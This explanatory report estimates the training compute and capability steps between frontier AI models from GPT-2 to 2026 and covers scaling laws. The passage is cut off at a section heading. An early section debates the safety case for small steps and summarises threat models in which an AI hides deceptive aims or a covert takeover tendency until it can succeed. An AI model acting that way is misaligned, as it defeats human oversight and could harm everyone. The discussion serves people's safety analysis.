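# How large the steps between frontier AI model generations have been, from GPT-2 to 2026

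## What a step between model generations is, and why its size matters

Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. Their developers then train them further to hold conversations, write software and do other work. Leading companies release these models in generations. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and was selling a GPT-6 series by late 2026, with lesser releases in between. Google, Anthropic and others have their own series. A new generation has usually come from more computing power, better methods or both. There are factual answers to how much computing power increased, how much better the resulting model was, and how long its developer examined it before starting on the next, but developers keep many of the relevant figures private.

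People ask these questions mostly because of a disagreement over safety. Some researchers and companies hope to make advanced AI safe by scaling in small steps and studying each model before building the next. Others doubt this could work even if everyone did it.

### The case for small steps

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people must solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system so capable that it kills everybody if it is misaligned. Engineers ordinarily get things right by failing and trying again, but nobody would survive this failure to try again. OpenAI addressed a similar worry in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its statement about AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said it would deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from operating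 each one, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Together, Yudkowsky's premise and OpenAI's policy give an argument for small steps. If nobody knows at what level of ability failures stop being survivable, short steps keep most failures survivable, so people can learn from them, and make the last safely tested system as similar as possible to the first dangerous one.

OpenAI also thought that developers might at some point need independent review before they start to train a system, that the most advanced efforts might have to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models, and that public standards should set out when to stop a training run. It expected a slower takeoff, or transition to very powerful AI, to be easier to make safe. However, in the text as reproduced on the Alignment Forum, OpenAI favoured an early start partly because it would leave less of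 a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that has built up without going into AI training and that a developer could suddenly use. On this reasoning, a long pause can make the next step larger, because chips accumulate while training stands still.

The main objection is that a small step can still cross a threshold. In the same 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that some problems will not show up at safe levels of ability. A system cannot deceive its programmers about its aims until it is able to, and it cannot weigh whether to replace them until it has that option. He returned to the point with examples from engineering in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked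 and collected in the feed lines over eleven months of flight. The probe travelled to Mars continuously, and NASA had experience from earlier probes and could test the hardware on the ground, but none of this reproduced eleven months of weightlessness. He wrote that trust between people raises the same difficulty. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because the person knows which sum is worth stealing.

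Critics accept the premise but dispute how much it implies. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) agreed that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before then. An alignment researcher replied more fully in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a response to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and in the discussion beneath it. He pictures a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility in the world. A tendency to act covertly would have to stay hidden through every generation until a model could succeed at it. He finds this very unlikely, because models that still fail at other tasks would have to succeed every time at hiding. He expects increasingly large failures along the way. If people ignore them and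 disaster follows, he wrote, they will have missed many chances to get it right.

The reply in the same discussion is that earlier failures may improve monitoring methods, but the real test comes only when a system can take over, and nobody can repeat that test. Neither side has shown that it is right. One commenter on *Irretrievability* described the dispute as quantitative, about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones. The commenter thought the historical analogies could not determine that amount.

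OpenAI has since published an example of what the objection predicts, in which a familiar measure changed modestly and an unforeseen ability appeared with it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company had posed open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results suddenly began after an upgrade to a better model. He wrote that nobody could have known beforehand at what point such abilities would appear. This is one company's account of one field, and it concerns skill at mathematics, not a propensity to deceive.

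Small steps are therefore at best part of a safety plan. With small steps, lessons from one model have to apply only to a slightly more capable one, but this helps only if someone uses the time between steps to learn those lessons.

### What developers and researchers measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run that produces a model, excluding the experiments that preceded it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because the totals are so large, researchers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10²⁴, so the compute multiple between the two models is 100. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) equated 10²⁷ FLOP with repeating GPT-2's entire training run a million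 times, or running a standard laptop for 30 million years.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model works on tasks. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal reinforces the attempts that succeed. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to produce reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer.

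Developers use loss to track how pretraining is going. To compute it, they take text that the model has not seen and look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always narrows the next token down to four equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.5.

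A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the text and the tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) used to measure it. Code is more predictable than prose, so its loss is lower. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to guess, which raises the loss per token even if the model understands the text equally well. One remedy for the tokenizer's effect is to report bits per byte, which is the total loss over a text divided by ln 2 and by the text's length in bytes. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that measure for comparisons between companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. No model can predict real text with certainty, so loss also has a floor above zero, and its value is unknown. Pachocki expects that as models near this floor, smaller and smaller drops in loss will accompany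 larger and larger gains in ability, so equal drops in loss need not reflect equal gains in ability.

Pachocki and Mowshowitz disagree more deeply about what loss leaves out. Pachocki treats pretraining as creating a model's abilities and post-training as drawing them out. Mowshowitz objects that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. He points to OpenAI's own chart, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. In his reading, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Measuring by loss alone would have shown almost no steps in those years, though users saw the models improve a great deal.

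Raw compute is also an incomplete measure, because methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by counting the compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same result. If a new recipe reaches a given loss with a third of the operations the old one took, a run ten times larger that also uses the new recipe is a thirtyfold step in effective compute, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. A developer can even take a large step in effective compute without raising raw compute. The size of the correction is uncertain. One reader commenting on the post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thought that figure too high but considered threefold too low. Part of the spread comes from what people count as the same result. Estimates based on benchmark scores include gains from post-training, and from developers tuning models to the tests, that estimates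 based on pretraining leave out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It measures what people care about more directly than compute or loss does, but only over a limited range of ability. OpenAI notes that most modern benchmarks would reveal little about GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the time of GPT-4, the best models scored too high on most tests from that earlier period to be distinguished by them. No single benchmark covers 2019 to 2026, so researchers have to link overlapping ones or combine many into an index.

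### Why version numbers are a poor unit

A generation is a model that its developer presents as a new major version, such as GPT-3 or GPT-4. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.3 are intermediate releases. For several years, each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer, so a new whole number implied about a hundred times the compute. GPT-5 broke this pattern, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

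Measured ability no longer follows version numbers. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. On this index, OpenAI's models gained about 3 points between o3-pro (June 2025) and GPT-5 Pro (October 2025), even though a new generation launched in between, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. They gained about 8 points between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026), which belong to the same generation, and those ranges do not overlap. Much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already appeared in reasoning models released under other names. Google has started naming models after chemical elements, and Mowshowitz says the logic behind the names keeps changing.

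Model names are still useful for looking things up, and developers still publish announcements and test reports under them. But someone who counts generations by name can miss a large step within one version number, or mistake what is mainly a new name for a large step.

### Two descriptions of the record

Two descriptions could fit the years since GPT-2. In the first, developers have taken modest steps and paused after each to study what they had built. This is close to how OpenAI presents itself. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it treats safety as a science and learns from iterative deployment. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it raises the possibility that the whole field should slow development to study systems more carefully as they near the ability to improve themselves. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI committed to unilaterally withholding further scaling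 "as needed". Two months later, Pachocki proposed a shared limit on development, with agreed criteria for passing it and further limits to follow. These are statements of intent, and learning from released products also aligns well with OpenAI's commercial strategy, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

On the other description, developers have made large leaps, and the gaps between leaps reflect commercial release cycles and the time it takes to build data centres. Transformer's account of GPT-5 offers some support for this. It reports that OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but was under intense market pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. Hardware also limits how often developers can make large leaps. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times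 larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, since it would require a fivefold increase each year. A developer on that schedule would leave long gaps between its largest models whether or not anyone used the time for safety research.

The same calendar of releases can therefore fit either description. Telling them apart requires knowing how large the step was in compute, in effective compute and in measured ability, and how long it was until the next one. The three measures of size may well differ. The time between steps can be counted from the end of training or from public release, and a model may stay inside a company for months between the two.

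It matters how much of the time between generations developers spent studying the finished model, and whether their findings ever shrank, delayed or stopped the next step. Testing a model for dangerous abilities counts as study, but waiting for chips or preparing a product for sale only lengthens the gap. A developer could examine every model for months and still train the next one at the size and on the date it had already planned. That would not be enough for the argument for small steps, which depends on people acting on what a survivable failure has taught them.

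## Training compute: how much each generation multiplied it

OpenAI published enough detail about GPT-3 for outsiders to work out its training compute. It withheld those details for GPT-4, and most leading developers now do the same. Almost every compute figure for a frontier model since 2023 is therefore an outside estimate, and an error in the estimate for either of two models distorts the multiple between them.

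### How outsiders estimate a training run

When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, training compute can be estimated as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the same calculation to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI gives 3 × 10²³.

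Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Counting all 671 billion would overstate its compute eighteenfold. The formula also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, both to generate attempts and to learn from them, and developers rarely disclose how much of it they do.

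Without those details, estimators can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined and Transformer cites. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at peak speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ from hardware and duration, which on these inputs implies a utilisation of about a third. Any error in the assumed utilisation changes the estimate proportionally. The choice of number format also affects the estimate, because Nvidia's newer chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

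For models with neither kind of disclosure, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve linking training compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median. To allow for algorithmic progress, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

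Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, where the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, and 2.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3 405B, where the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, because the extra computation they do while answering may change the relation between training compute and score. It also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and probably had better algorithms, so the method would have overestimated its training compute.

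An average error of a factor of 2.2 is large compared with most of the recent steps. Epoch AI's central estimates put GPT-4o's training compute at 1.8 times GPT-4's. If the GPT-4o estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, the true multiple could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 4, so the two runs may have used the same amount of compute.

### Estimates for the main models

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The estimates and confidence grades are Epoch AI's unless a row lists another source. Each multiple is one estimate divided by another.

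| Model and year | Estimated FLOP | Basis | Confidence | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 10²¹ | Round comparison in Transformer | Order of magnitude | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Parameters and tokens | Ungraded; OpenAI disclosed the inputs | about 300 × GPT-2 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and time | Low precision | 70 × GPT-3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low precision | 1.8 × GPT-4 |
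| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low precision | 3 × GPT-4 |
| GPT-4.5, alternative | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ | Arithmetic from Epoch AI's chip and time ranges | Ungraded | 6–27 × GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Below GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's judgement | "Very likely" | under 1 × GPT-4.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low precision | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low precision | 2.3 × Claude 3 Opus |
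| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Anthropic's remarks on cost | Low precision | 0.9 × Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative | 9 × Claude 3 Opus |
| Grok 2 (2024) | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Chips and time | High precision | – |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips and time | High precision | 15 × Grok 2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Conflicting claims about xAI's largest run | Disputed | Unclear |
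| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 0.5–1.3 × 10²⁷ | Forum estimates from chips and time | Speculative | 3–9 × Claude Opus 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No figure | OpenAI calls it its largest run | – | Unknown |

Even the high-precision figures for Grok depend partly on statements from xAI and Musk, and the Claude figures are less certain. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3 to 12 times as much as Claude 3 Opus. Its evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

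### About a hundredfold per generation, up to GPT-4

The multiples in the table roughly match the usual account of a hundredfold step per whole-numbered GPT. GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times that of GPT-3. The GPT-2 figure is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, so the first multiple could easily be half or twice as large.

GPT-3 came little more than a year after GPT-2, while GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. Epoch AI's study of growth up to May 2024 found that training compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, but Epoch thinks much of this was language models catching up with the rest of the field. Until about the middle of 2020, close to GPT-3's launch, the largest training runs were for other kinds of AI, so developers could scale language models quickly with hardware and budgets that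 others had already shown to be possible. Once language models reached the frontier, growth among the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year (90 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.3), and developers have since had to wait for bigger clusters before attempting bigger runs.

GPT-4 was on that slower trend. Extrapolating from GPT-3, Epoch AI would have predicted that the largest model in March 2023 would take 10²⁵ FLOP to train if compute grew fourfold a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew fivefold. GPT-4's training compute falls between the two. Its seventyfold increase over 2.8 years is about 4.6-fold a year, which would multiply compute by about 100 over three years.

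After 2020, then, a hundredfold jump in compute between generations came mostly from how long a company waited between models. A company on the same trend could have taken smaller steps, training a model each year with four or five times the compute of the last and studying each one, and still reached GPT-4's scale on the same date. OpenAI trained models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, including GPT-3.5, but outsiders do not know enough about their compute to say how evenly they filled the gap.

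### Why estimates for GPT-4.5 differ

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the clearest case of two methods giving different estimates for one model. Estimates based on benchmark scores put its training compute at three times GPT-4's, while other accounts put it near ten times.

One reason to expect a tenfold increase is OpenAI's naming. If a whole version number means a hundredfold increase, half a number means tenfold on a logarithmic scale. The hardware evidence is better. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI relied on the cluster size and the length of the run instead of its own FLOP figure for GPT-4.5, because it had more evidence about them. It used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drawing on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and 90 to 165 days of training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation,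 the low ends give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends about 5.7 × 10²⁶, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a tenfold increase is well within the plausible range.

Estimating GPT-4.5's compute from its cost gives a similar result. Epoch AI has used about $200 million as an illustrative pretraining cost. At $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI considers the industry norm, that buys 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. This is about seven times GPT-4's training compute. In the same article, Epoch AI also suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4, which would make the multiple higher.

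Estimates based on benchmark scores probably understate GPT-4.5's training compute because the model performed disappointingly for its size. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The largest model in Epoch AI's published accuracy test used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an estimate for GPT-4.5 also has to extrapolate beyond the range Epoch AI could check.

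The hardware estimate is therefore the better guide to GPT-4.5. Benchmark-based estimates also cannot show how much ability a given amount of compute produces, because they assume a relationship between the two. The rows that use them don't belong in a comparison between the table and test scores.

### Under three times GPT-4 for two and a half years

GPT-4.5 was unusual for its time, because most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The compute of the largest runs was meanwhile growing about fivefold a year, which would have multiplied GPT-4's compute by 56 over the same period.

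According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It used 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4, close to the roughly 18 times that a trend of 4.6-fold growth a year would have predicted for the largest model by February 2025. But the largest training runs no longer reliably produced the best models. Transformer reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to brute-force a result when better algorithms were harder to come by.

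Reasoning models made small increases in training compute attractive. For its spending analysis, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's o-series models were built on GPT-4o or its smaller version, and that the extra training used 1 to 30 per cent as much compute as the base model. On that assumption, going from GPT-4o to o1 multiplied total training compute by no more than 1.3. Google also seems to have trained a successor with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro used about a third as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, although Google sold Ultra as a larger class of model.

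A shortage of chips also held developers back. OpenAI could not have taken its usual hundredfold step in 2025 at any price it was likely to pay. You estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) at the start of that year, and a run a hundred times GPT-4's size would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly half that size, would have taken at least 200,000 chips and tied up around half of OpenAI's fleet for three months. The company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, and You called committing so many to one run "pretty irresponsible".

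### The GPT-5 exception

Epoch AI's article on why GPT-5 broke the pattern gives no point estimate of the model's training compute. If GPT-5 was like most other leading models of the period, it used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times what GPT-4 used.

Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Researchers then developed the reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models, and developers found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Because post-training made up only about 1 per cent of the compute budget, tripling it added only about 2 per cent to the total. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model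 that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. It cautions that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

These savings explain how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and get something better again. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning at a new scale takes many trial runs and many carefully designed training tasks, and a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through those tasks. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.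 A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial because OpenAI has not published compute figures for either model. Transformer's similar account adds little independent support because the Epoch AI article was a key source for it. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, it is also unclear whether the larger model's compute should count towards GPT-5. Counting it could remove the exception. Epoch AI raises the possibility that OpenAI did this but does not claim that it happened.

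Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining after eight months. After that, tripling post-training again would take about as much compute as tripling the whole training run. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this growth could not continue for much more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

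### Compute spent on experiments

Training compute fell with GPT-5, but OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall to develop than GPT-4.5. Most of the compute used outside the final training run goes to experiments, including derisking runs, which test a training recipe before the company commits to it.

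Epoch AI based its $5 billion figure for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI's ranges for the chips, duration and hourly price of GPT-4.5's final training run imply that it cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even at the top of that range, OpenAI's largest final run took under a quarter of its research and development compute for the year. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as completely reliable.

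Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained why companies spend so much on experiments. In a podcast remark that Transformer reported, he said a developer should be sure it has the algorithm right before betting a large run on it. Experiments matter to anyone hoping that small steps make AI safer, because developers have usually trained many smaller models before a new generation appears, so the step may look more gradual to them than to the public. But derisking runs are meant to test whether a recipe will work at scale, and companies seldom publish what they trained along the way or whether they examined it for dangerous behaviour.

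### What is known about 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the available evidence supports Epoch AI's forecast. The company told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that is right, Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the GPU figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but does not say how compute was split among them.

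PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the hardware was the company's Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems. OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 refers to GPUs, not to server racks as the magazine assumed. Each rack holds 72 GPUs. A Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ if OpenAI trained mostly with 8-bit numbers. That would be 37 to 74 times GPT-4's training compute, about 3.5 years later, but less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁷ expected from a 4.5-fold yearly trend. OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run, the utilisation or the number format, and "more than 100,000" is only a minimum, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

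The only training compute figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are estimates posted on an online forum. One poster first suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's overall chip supply, then lowered this to about 5 × 10²⁶. The lower figure assumes that Anthropic used a third of a data centre with some 500,000 Amazon Trainium 2 chips for three months at about 30 per cent utilisation. Another poster assumed 300,000 of the same chips at 40 per cent utilisation and got about 1.3 × 10²⁷. The last two estimates differ almost entirely because of guesses about how many chips Anthropic set aside and how well it used them. Anthropic has confirmed none of these inputs.

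In 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra and Mythos Preview may both have come close to that scale a year early, but the evidence is too weak to say whether either reached it, and an unknown part of each run was reinforcement learning. Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are less unusual than they were when Grok 3 appeared. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, or about 10 and 80 in alternative scenarios. It counted only models with their own new training run, so several releases built on one base model count as one.

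### Effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4

These multiples are all in raw compute. They are larger in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3 in late May 2020 and GPT-4 about 2.8 years later, in March 2023. A commonly used estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, which compounds to 3^2.8, or about 22-fold, over that period. Multiplying this by the 70-fold increase in raw compute gives an increase in effective compute of about 1,500-fold.

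The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is by far the least certain input. At twofold a year, algorithms contribute a factor of 7 and the effective multiple falls to about 490. At fivefold, they contribute about 90 and it rises to about 6,300. The raw estimate for GPT-4 matters less, since an error of 1.5 times would move the central result to between about 1,000 and 2,300. One forum writer uses 500 as a rule of thumb for a whole GPT generation, near the bottom of the range from 490 to 6,300. On the threefold assumption, raw compute accounts for about 58 per cent of the step on a logarithmic scale, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate that increases in scale produced about two-thirds of the performance gains in language models over the decade to 2024.

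The same calculation gives GPT-5 a much larger step than its raw compute suggests. GPT-5 appeared about 2.4 years after GPT-4, enough for a factor of 14 at threefold a year. If it used one to three times GPT-4's raw compute, its effective compute was 14 to about 40 times GPT-4's. Including Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold compute saving from reasoning techniques raises this to between 140 and about 400 times, though the threefold yearly rate may already include some of that saving. Even the highest figure is well below the central estimate for GPT-3 to GPT-4. This wide range is a problem for companies that schedule safety evaluations by growth in effective compute, because the same new model could be one evaluation interval beyond the last or several.

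## Scaling experiments: what a given increase in compute buys

Two released models usually differ in their data, training methods and post-training as well as in compute, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the extra compute. Researchers come closer with scaling experiments, in which they train a series of models in the same way, vary only model size or the amount of text, and fit a curve to the results. Developers use these curves to plan large runs, because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

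### The power law linking loss to compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of compute. If a developer divides the compute well between model size and training text, the loss is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the tokenizer. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Every further tenfold step cuts it by another 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from this line at the top of their range, but they pointed out that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

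Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third the penalty for limited training text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Most of the misfit came from rounding in the published constants. The rest arose because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as that team confirmed. The corrected formula is

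L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

By the 6ND rule, a model with 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about the same as GPT-3. The penalties for limited model size and limited data are 0.092 and 0.085, which add to the floor of 1.817 to give a loss of 1.994. To use ten times the compute, a developer would multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, giving 158 billion parameters and 3.16 trillion tokens. The penalties would shrink to 0.061 and 0.056, and the loss would fall to 1.934. This removes a third of the gap to the floor but cuts the loss itself by only 3 per cent. The next tenfold step would lower the loss by 0.04, compared with 0.06 for this one.

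The formula without a floor gives 11 per cent for the same step. The disagreement depends partly on scale. If the model starts with a thousandth of the compute, the corrected formula gives a cut of about 8 per cent. Neither formula is reliable far outside the range in which researchers fitted it. The largest models used to fit the formula with a floor had about 16 billion parameters, so even the starting point of the worked example is an extrapolation. The floor is also uncertain, since the original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

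The two teams also disagreed about how to use extra compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team thought the results differed partly because Kaplan's team had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which understated how well short runs could perform.

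The team then tested its advice at scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Its average on a collection of 62 other tasks was 65.1 per cent, compared with Gopher's 54.4. By the corrected formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), so the balance may not explain the whole gain.

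### Eight sizes of GPT-3 and a forecast for GPT-4

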